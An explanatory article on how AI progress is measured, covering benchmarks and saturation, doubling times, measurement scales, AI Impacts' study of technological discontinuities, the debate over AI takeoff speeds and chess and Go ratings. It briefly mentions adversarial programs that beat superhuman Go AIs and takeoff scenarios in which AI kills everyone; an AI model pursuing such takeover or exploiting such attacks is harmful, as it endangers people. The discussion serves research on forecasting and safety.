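# Measuring AI progress since the 1950s: trends, sudden jumps and revived ideas

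## What AI progress means and how it can be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as playing chess or proving a theorem. In the simplest sense, AI progress means that machines do more of these things, do them better, or do them with fewer resources. People have made claims about its speed since the 1950s, but these claims have rarely agreed, partly because people measured different things and partly because they used scales that could not support their conclusions.

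Intelligence is a poor measure of AI progress because people keep changing what counts as intelligent. *Conjoined Twins*, a history of the field's early decades in Communications of the ACM, describes how the computing enthusiast Edmund Berkeley considered any machine a mechanical brain if it handled information and flexibly controlled the sequence of its own operations. By that standard, mechanical brains existed before the field had a name. In the 1950s, AI's founders narrowed the field to tasks that computers did badly, so tasks stopped counting as AI once ordinary programs could do them well. Phones now beat grandmasters at chess, and people have mostly concluded that chess does not take intelligence. Measuring progress requires a standard that does not change, such as a fixed set of questions or a count of arithmetic operations.

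### A short chronology

- 1950: Alan Turing proposes replacing the question "can a machine think?" with a test of imitating a person in written conversation.
- 1956: John McCarthy hosts a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on "artificial intelligence", a term from his proposal of the year before.
- 1958: Frank Rosenblatt presents the perceptron, a simple neural network (a web of artificial neurons that learns from examples).
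- 1966 and 1973: Critical reports on machine translation in the United States and on AI research in Britain lead to funding cuts.
- Around 1980: Companies begin to adopt expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists.
- 1986: David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularise backpropagation, a way to work out how each connection in a layered network should change.
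- 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match.
- 2012: AlexNet, a neural network, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.
- 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer, the network design behind modern language models (systems that learn to predict and produce text).
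- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2024: OpenAI previews o1, the first reasoning model, which learns by trial and reward to work through a problem at length before answering.
- 2026: Mathematicians and AI systems settle hundreds of open problems from September on, and in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers.

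Dates like these show the order of events but almost nothing about the pace of progress. They also mix different kinds of facts. Deep Blue's match was a performance result, the transformer was a new method, and the funding cuts followed from opinions about the field.

### Performance, inputs and judgement

Evidence of performance shows what systems can do, such as win games, answer questions and produce valid proofs. The best of it is hard to dispute. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, and within a day dozens of people had compiled it and several independent checking programs had accepted it. Most performance evidence is less conclusive. It covers only what somebody thought to test and knew how to score, which favours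 well-defined tasks with clear answers.

The main inputs to AI development are training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and algorithms, whose improvement reduces the compute needed for the same result. Researchers can count operations in the same unit for a program from 1960 and a model from 2026, while no exam allows such a comparison. But these inputs do not directly measure ability. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it wanted to understand model production better in order to correlate inputs such as compute with outputs such as capabilities, as Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a study of how AI companies define danger levels, cites Anthropic for the point that doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

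Progress can also be judged by what knowledgeable people say about how far the field has come and where it will go. An early example is Turing's guess in 1950 that educated people would take another 50 years to accept talk of thinking machines. Experts can weigh things that no test captures, such as whether a proof contains a new idea, but their reactions also depend on what they expected. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. In November, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating described that result as a colossal shock. *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026) quotes Keating as calling the proof of the full hypothesis "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Shock has no unit, so this comparison can't be used in calculations, but it shows which result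 Keating considers bigger.

### Benchmarks and saturation

Most evidence of AI performance comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark stops being useful once it is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish one system from another.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure this for 60 language-model benchmarks. For each benchmark, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance could produce. Suppose the best model gets 95% and the fifth 93% on a test of 10,000 questions. Their formula deliberately treats a large test as if it were much smaller (here, 100 questions), so the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points and a two-point gap means little. Their index, which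 runs from 0 to 1, is then 0.70, the bottom of the band they label high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 fell in that band or the one above it.

That count is less certain than it appears. When Akhtar and colleagues changed the allowance for test size, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed largely the same, but only about a fifth of them remained in the same band. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark can count as saturated even if five models all score close to 40%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a better model can end it.

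Saturation damages the historical record more than it damages any single comparison. When a test saturates, researchers write a harder one, and scores on the new test do not continue the old series, so seventy years of benchmarks have left only short series of scores. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of somebody looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013, who might have predicted the scores for 2015 but could not have known that reading comprehension would begin improving rapidly after 2016.

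### Linear scales, logarithmic scales and doubling times

One way round the problem is to measure in a unit that outlives any particular test. The evaluation group METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) uses human working time: how long a task takes a skilled person, for the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites METR's finding that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, mainly on software and research-engineering tasks. A system that starts at one hour and follows that trend would develop like this:

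| Months elapsed | Task length (hours) | Hours gained since last row | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 28 | 16 | 8 | 4 |

This is an exponential trend, meaning the quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. On a linear scale, where equal distances represent equal amounts, the last doubling adds as much height as all the earlier growth combined. A linear chart of exponential growth therefore always seems to have taken off recently, whatever its end date. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the distance from one hour to two is the same as from eight to sixteen, and exponential growth appears as a straight line.

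The doubling time is the elapsed time divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the end value to the start value. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 45-fold rise, or about 5.5 doublings, in 29 months, so the doubling time is a little over five months. Two endpoints are a weak basis for a trend, but the calculation is the same with more of them.

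For a quantity on an exponential trend, acceleration means that the doubling time gets shorter and stays shorter. A steady doubling time does not count, even though each row adds more hours than the one before.

### Why "how fast" needs equal steps

All of this assumes that the numbers can be meaningfully subtracted and divided, which is often untrue. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. Mineral hardness is measured on an ordinal scale, which ranks stones, so any other numbers that keep the same order would work as well. Celsius temperature is an interval scale, on which every degree represents the same difference in temperature. A rise of ten degrees is twice a rise of five, but ten degrees is not twice as hot as five, because the zero is arbitrary.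 Lengths and durations are measured on ratio scales, which have both equal units and a true zero. Stevens held that logarithms are strictly proper only on ratio scales.

Speed is an amount of change divided by time. With an ordinal scale there is order but no amount, so one can say that this year's system is better than last year's and cannot say whether progress slowed down. Suppose the best system on some test improves over three years as follows:

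| Year | Correct answers | Error rate | Questions per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 5 |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 10 |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 20 |

The system's share of correct answers rose by ten percentage points in the first year and five in the second, which looks like slowing progress. Its error rate halved each year, which looks steady, and the average number of questions per error grew by five and then by ten, which looks like acceleration. All three measures are accurate and describe the same answers on the same test. The percentages are a sound count of correct answers, but as a measure of ability they are only guaranteed to rank the results, not to show how far apart they are.

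Chess has the same difficulty. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of winning against a given opponent, and those odds grew exponentially. It is unclear which description is the natural one. Hours of human work have a similar problem. They measure duration on a ratio scale, but it is a further assumption that going from one hour to two is as big an advance in ability as going from eight to sixteen. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, complains that AI evaluation seldom engages with measurement theory at all, which seems fair. Some researchers doubt that an interval scale for general capability exists, a problem that most affects indices combining many tests.

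### Jumps, accelerations and thresholds

Even on a good scale, three different events can produce the same surprising data point. For example, scores on a test might rise by 10 points a year, then reach 60 in year 4 instead of the expected 40.

| Year | Score: one-off jump | Score: change of slope | Score: threshold | Ability behind the threshold case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
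| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| 6 | 80 | 120 | 80 | 60 |

A jump raises the level once, after which progress continues at the old rate. Here the jump adds 20 extra points, or two years of progress at the old rate, and researchers usually state the size of a discontinuity in years like this. An acceleration raises the rate itself, and in this example its scores differ from those of a jump only in year 5. In the threshold case, ability rises steadily throughout, but the test contains a block of questions, worth 20 points, that all become solvable once ability passes 35. The scores match those of the jump in every year, so only a finer measure of the underlying ability can separate the two cases, however many more years of scores are collected.

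Pretraining loss, a language model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, could be such a finer measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts it at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once it had fallen below 0.8. Nobody could have said in advance what those levels would be. That fits the threshold pattern, though developers had also added reasoning training by then, so the lower loss was not the only change.

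Noise can be mistaken for any of the three. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours on METR's measure, twice the previous leader's score from two months earlier. Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers nearly four doublings, which would take more than two years at the trend rate of one every seven months.

A dispute in 2026 was about whether AI progress had jumped once or accelerated. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend on the company's internal index of many benchmarks. According to Anthropic's analysis, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, fell back to within about one point of the earlier trend line, which had been rising 13.6 points a year. This made the Mythos Preview result look like a one-time jump.

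In November METR published a study based on Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and found development running about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models' scores alone could still fit a single jump, but argues that the internal models' scores rule this out. METR used a fixed baseline, March 2024 to October 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that an analyst who instead refits the trend every year absorbs each speed-up into the baseline and may never detect a break. The evidence now favours an acceleration, but its size is much less certain. METR's interval runs from about 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and Anthropic redacted enough of the report that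 outsiders cannot fully check it.

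## How sudden jumps in technology are defined and counted

A jump in AI would be less surprising if other technologies had often jumped too. From 2015 to 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such jumps, or discontinuities, in the history of ships, bridges, explosives and much else. They wanted evidence on the long-running dispute about whether AI will advance gradually or abruptly. Katja Grace and colleagues measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, and found ten that they considered both large and clear.

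### The dispute about AI

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog how fast AI would advance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which people would improve many technologies over decades or centuries and each would help them invent the next.

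Yudkowsky expects abrupt gains in AI. One argument for this is that humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet human abilities grew very quickly compared with everything evolution had produced before, so AI abilities might also shoot up at some point. A second argument is that some technologies achieve little until they cross a threshold. The first nuclear reactor was close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it did, but being close was of little use. Similarly, the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not just slower versions of their successful aircraft.

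Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI progress will be continuous. He reasons that a worse version of something usually comes first because it is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would already change the world nearly as much. He replies to the argument about chimpanzees by saying that evolution was not selecting for general intelligence until recently and made continuous progress once it was. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises that reply, though its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast change.

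"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, and fast if it took minutes to days. AI Impacts notes that it usually remains unclear what would count as takeoff, and quotes a more precise definition from Christiano. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by an average of about 19% a year, compared with 100% for output that doubles in one.

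Some people find it hard to picture AI adding so much to the economy before it becomes superintelligent, an objection that *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes. One reply to that post supposes that AI can fully replace human workers and that its output triples every year. If human output stays at 1 unit, the numbers are:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
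| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output grows 1.98-fold in the first four years and doubles in the fifth, so this would count as a slow takeoff if human output also grew a little. Annual growth would still rise from 2% to 100% in four years. Unlike either curve, Yudkowsky's main expectation is that growth will stay at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds.

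AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) set out to count sudden jumps in past technological progress. It points out that if advanced AI arrives in a large jump, it is more likely to come early and to shift power suddenly. In that case, preparing for a surprise will be more useful than extrapolating current trends. Christiano thinks the historical evidence favours continuous progress, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

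### From a suggestion to a number of years

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists their sources as questions on Facebook and Quora, conversations, a bounty offered to readers and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs.

They then needed a metric for each case. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, they could have used pounds cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning or the number of injuries. They preferred metrics that looked likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. They excluded metrics contrived to contain a jump, and metrics nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

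Next they chose a past trend for each data point. A researcher judged whether progress so far looked linear or exponential and where the relevant stretch began, then took the average rate between the first and last points of that stretch. The size of the jump follows from one of two formulas:

- Linear trend: years ahead = (new value − last value) ÷ yearly gain − years elapsed
- Exponential trend: years ahead = log(new value ÷ last value) ÷ log(yearly growth factor) − years elapsed

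In AI Impacts' example, a metric that had been gaining two units a year rose from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so subtracting the five years that passed leaves a 95-year discontinuity. Because of this subtraction, a century of stagnation followed by a sudden catch-up does not count as a discontinuity.

AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. Finally, a researcher judged whether the jump was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it. The results depend heavily on this judgement.

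### The same leap on different scales

Suppose a metric has doubled every five years and then leaps from 100 to 1,600. That is four doublings, or 20 years of progress. But someone who draws a straight line at the metric's current slope gets a different answer. The slope at 100 is 100 × ln 2 ÷ 5, about 13.9 units a year, so the 1,500 extra units represent 108 years. Averaging over a longer past, as AI Impacts did with linear trends, makes the line flatter still. Leaving out the time since the last record, the results are:

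| Assumed trend | Progress per year | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | doubling every 5 years | 20 |
| Linear, at the current slope | 13.9 units | 108 |
| Linear, average of the previous 25 years | 3.9 units | 387 |

The same leap can therefore be moderate or large, depending on the curve used for the past trend. For a leap above a rising trend, the exponential formula always gives a smaller number than the linear average over the same period. AI Impacts leaned towards exponential curves in ambiguous cases, which was the cautious choice.

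Nuclear weapons count as a large jump on either an exponential or a straight-line trend. Explosive power per kilogram, relative to TNT, rose from about 0.5 around the year 800 to 1.85 in 1942, and the Fat Man bomb reached about 4,500 in 1945. On an exponential trend, that jump equals about 6,800 years of progress at the earlier rate, which AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds to seven thousand. On a straight-line trend, it equals 3.8 million years. Leaving gunpowder out of the exponential trend still gives more than three thousand years.

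The case is less clear for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to 35 in 1986, or 0.41 a year. A ceramic called YBa2Cu3O7 then reached 93 kelvin in 1987. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) treats the earlier trend as linear and puts the jump at 140 years of progress at the previous rate. An exponential trend through the same endpoints gives less than 35 years, which would be too few for it to count as a large jump.

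### Ten large jumps and many smaller ones

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 trends, although the post's summary and the project's main page both have 38. These are the ten events that produced large, robust discontinuities:

| Event | Year | Metric | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
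| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | about 130 |
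| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Five more events produced moderate robust jumps: the warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009). Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of trend, and often at least a hundred, but the earlier trends were too unclear to make this remarkable. The 63 events produced 88 discontinuities, because one event can cause a jump in several metrics.

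An older version of AI Impacts' page lists 17 trends and 68 discontinuities. It counts only the trends in which the researchers had found a jump, so the comparable figure for April 2020 is 20 trends, not 38. The researchers had also expanded the project by then, which raised the total number of discontinuities from 68 to 88 but the number representing more than a century of progress only from 37 to 39.

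About a third of the trends had at least one large robust jump. On average, these jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress and occurred roughly once per thousand years in a trend. Grace concluded that such jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not very common.

### When jumps happened

Some jumps in one measure happened when a technology crossed a threshold in another. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, which would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners. But aircraft could not set a transatlantic speed record until they could fly some 1,600 miles. They got faster for 16 years without affecting the record, and when two pilots crossed nonstop in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Ballistic missiles similarly have to fly extremely fast to cover the distance, and Grace argues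 that someone who watched rocket speeds could have predicted the jump they produced. Both sides of the AI dispute can use these cases, because the records did jump, as Yudkowsky would expect, but people could have predicted the jumps using a finer measure.

Grace (2015) suggests a physical cause for the jump in nuclear weapons in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*. Matter typically stores about a hundred thousand times more nuclear energy than chemical energy per unit of mass, and a wide gap separates the most energetic chemical fuel from the least energetic nuclear one. The United States also spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the wartime project that built the bomb.

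Other jumps needed little new technology. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel seems to have built the *Great Eastern* mainly because he wanted an enormous ship, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, was inaccurate and carried a small payload, but its purpose was to frighten people. Perhaps engineers could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to.

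This fits a broader pattern in Grace's data. Product features, meaning useful qualities that are not the main point of the product, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, against 0.7 for all other metrics. Jumps may be rarer where many people work directly on improving the metric, which would make them less likely in AI, but Grace leaves that as an open question. Another possible explanation is that features are easier to measure.

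Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a fairly sharp change of rate, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a warning of further fast progress, and the same event is often both a jump and the start of an acceleration.

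Fame was a poor predictor of whether an invention had caused a sudden jump. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. After the printing press was invented, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, but the jump in output was not much bigger than others in nearby centuries, and the data are noisy.

### How far the count can be trusted

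AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps, so its sample cannot show how common they are in technology generally. Its researchers acknowledge this and call their figures a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* tried a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably did not have jumps in mind. Twelve of them, or 24%, seemed to have had a big discontinuity. Sempere guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, or 8% of the sample.

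A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group's 32% figure covered only cases that had already passed an initial screening. The two lists had eight technologies in common, and AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three of them, all large and robust. Sempere's range of 8% to 24% is probably a better starting point for any given technology, but it is based on one person's quick reading about each technology.

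When a jump is measured in years of earlier progress, it looks larger if that progress was slow. The record for the tallest structure ever built rose by an average of 1.4 centimetres a year between 10,000 BC and 1884, so the 131 metres that the Eiffel Tower added equal more than nine thousand years of progress at that rate. Compared with the recent trend in structures still standing, the tower was only 54 years ahead. AI Impacts accepted the smaller figure as robust and rejected the larger one, as its filter was meant to do. The reason the Pyramid of Djoser passed the filter is less clear, since the trend before it consists of a rise from 5 to 13 metres over some seven thousand years.

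The number of jumps also depends on the period each trend covers. Land speed records contain four jumps of 12 to 25 years if they are split into several shorter trends, but none of ten years or more if one straight line covers them all. The size of a jump depends on the shape of the curve. Warships had been growing roughly along a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date, and against that trend the ship *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead instead of about 400.

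Some jumps disappear when the metric changes. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts estimates that an early nuclear bomb cost $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, not counting development, while TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. The TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The choice of metric matters for the AI dispute because some theories of continuous progress predict smooth improvement in cost-effectiveness far more strongly than in power per kilogram.

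Commenting on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a follow-up from AI Impacts, one reader objects that the nuclear bomb's energy density, not its price, shaped the post-war world. The reader adds, "Zoom in far enough and any curve looks smooth, including a hard AI takeoff." The post's author replies that they are not proposing a law of continuity, and that the history of nuclear weapons should make people more worried about advanced AI.

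The data have errors too. Grace thought corrections might change the list of robust events by one or two but would have been surprised by a change of more than three. AI Impacts' *Continuity of progress* (2020) includes a note from January 2023 that the telecommunications study has uncorrected mistakes, which probably do not affect its conclusion.

For AI, the biggest weakness of this definition is that it measures jumps in calendar years. When a field moves fast, even an enormous leap may equal only a few years of progress at the earlier rate. The task length that METR measures doubles about every seven months, so a ten-year jump would require about 17 doublings, an increase of about 145,000-fold. A commenter on Sempere's post calculates that a secret $1 trillion AI project, at a time when the largest projects cost about $100 million, would have been slightly less than four years ahead of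 the trend in computing power, too little to count even as a moderate discontinuity. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in either of the AI trends it examined, chess ratings and the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won, but this is weaker evidence of smooth progress than it sounds.

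## Playing strength at checkers, chess and Go

Board games provide the longest continuous record of AI performance. A program played checkers in 1951, and another played complete games of chess by 1957. The rules have not changed since, and nobody has to judge who won, so results from different decades are easier to compare than scores on most tests.

### The Elo rating

The Elo rating turns wins, draws and losses into a scale of playing strength. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is higher than another's by *d*, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

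Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1 ÷ 1.316, or about 0.76. The stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games, though the formula doesn't specify how many come from draws. *performance trends in ai* (srconstantin, 2017) gives the same rule as a ratio. For a lead of *d* points, the ratio of the two players' expected scores is 10^(*d*/400) to 1, so each extra 400 points multiplies this ratio by ten.

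Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to every player would change no prediction. A rating from a list of chess programs is therefore only loosely comparable with one from human tournaments. Elo also assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A will do even better against C. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacking programs that violate this assumption by beating extremely strong Go programs but losing to human amateurs.

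### Chess from Bernstein to Stockfish

Alan Turing devised a chess program before a computer could run it, so he worked out its moves by hand. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that each move took 15 to 30 minutes and that the method looked only two moves ahead. Alex Bernstein's 1957 program ran on an IBM mainframe and could play a full game. In 1967 Mac Hack became the first program to enter a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four against amateurs.

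IBM's Deep Blue, which evaluated 200 million positions a second, first played Garry Kasparov in February 1996. It won the opening game but lost the match 4–2 (Internet Chess Club, 2025). IBM then upgraded the machine heavily, and it won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. That score corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo points, but six games are a poor measure of strength. If Deep Blue had lost the last game instead of winning it, the same calculation would have put it 58 points behind.

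AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) therefore dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the best program's rating passed the highest that any human had reached by 2020. These are some of the ratings along the way:

| Year | Program | Elo rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | Later estimate, source unknown |
| Around 1980 | Best programs | about 2,000 | Historical estimate |
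| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 | Swedish list |
| 2020 | Best program | 3,558 | Swedish list |
| 2021 | Stockfish 14 | 3,745 | CCRL list of fast games |

A human beginner is rated about 800, and Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2,882 in 2014. Thompson and colleagues put the best program 665 points above that. If human and program ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen at his peak could expect about one draw every 23 games and no wins. Chessdom's *New record* reports that Stockfish has since passed 3,700 on a different list, the Top Chess Engine Championship's.

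### The Swedish list and the jump of 2008

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated chess programs since 1984 by playing them against each other on standard computers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* took the top rating at the end of each year up to 2018 and treated the trend as a straight line. No jump in the ratings equalled ten or more years of progress at the trend's rate. The most notable jump, in 2008, equalled about four years.

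That jump had two causes. Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that the association had moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, which raised the average program by 120 points. A new version of Rybka also took the lead at that time. Two other rating lists jumped then without changing their computers, so the software had advanced as well. Four years of progress at the earlier rate of about 50 points a year is 200 points, and the new hardware could account for more than half of that.

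After 2008 the ratings hardly changed for several years, and Grace noted in 2013 that the smooth progress seemed to have broken down. Progress later resumed, and between 2006 and 2020 the top Swedish rating rose by 656 points, or 47 a year, almost exactly the old rate.

A jump equal to ten years of progress would put a new program about 500 rating points above the trend, making it roughly an 18 to 1 favorite against a program on the trend. The Swedish record rules out jumps that large, but progress in some years could still have been well above average.

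### How much came from faster computers

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and the number of positions multiplies with each step. With ten moves available at each turn, looking four moves ahead would mean checking 10,000 positions, and six would mean a million. Computing power therefore has to grow exponentially for ratings to rise steadily. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) used the linear rise in Elo ratings to argue that exponential improvement in inputs can produce less than exponential improvement in performance. Some readers objected that steady gains in Elo can themselves be read as exponential, and Ord makes the same point.

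Thompson and colleagues compared 31 chess programs and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. Differences in computing power statistically explained 88% of the variation in ratings. But software improved over the same decades, so some of the gains attributed to hardware may have come from better programming. Grace estimated that hardware caused about half of the progress, though the evidence was very noisy. One earlier analysis left no role for software in the progress between 1978 and 1989, which Grace considered implausible.

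A cleaner method is to run the same program at different speeds. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) did this with Stockfish 8, a chess engine from 2016. Hippke limited how many positions the engine could search, ran 10,000 matches between it and slower copies of itself and older engines, and matched each speed to the computers of a given year. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850, at the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994. Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997.

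Hippke estimated the largest gap between old and new software at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The experiment kept memory constant, which may have made the simulated old machines seem stronger than the real ones were. The gap shrank on the slowest computers, where even good software can do little.

That last result makes it harder to divide progress between hardware and software. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano pointed out that programmers write each engine for the computers of its day, so a new engine may be much better than an old one on a fast machine but only somewhat better on a slow one. He proposed comparing old and new engines on both kinds of machine, and offered prizes for doing so.

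In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first ran Rebel 6.0, an engine from the 1990s, on new hardware against modern Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match could not show the size of the gap. Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster between those years, but this speed-up gave the older version only 189 rating points. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13.

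The two versions are 631 points apart in the developers' own tests but 379 apart on a list that includes many engines, because games between versions of one program exaggerate the difference. Hippke divided the 189 points gained from hardware by each gap and concluded that computing power explained 30% to 50% of the progress. However, both gaps appear to compare the versions on equal hardware, so they would measure software alone. If so, the 189 points should be added to the total, which lowers hardware's share to between 23% and 33%. Counted in doublings, software contributed five and hardware three, so hardware's share is 38%. The test covered only fast games, but software contributed at least half of the recent gains on any of these calculations.

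### Go before AlphaGo

Amateur Go grades run from 30 kyu, for beginners, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upwards. Each grade of difference is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places on the board at the start. Handicaps let people measure the strength of Go programs long before the programs could win an even game. In 1997 Handtalk, then the leading program, took an 11-stone handicap against three young Taiwanese trainees and beat two of them. On the scale used in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, this result put Handtalk at about 6 kyu, the level of an average amateur.

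Grace estimated that Go programs gained about one stone a year for three decades, though unevenly. In one series of challenges, the smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, but did not fall in another three years.

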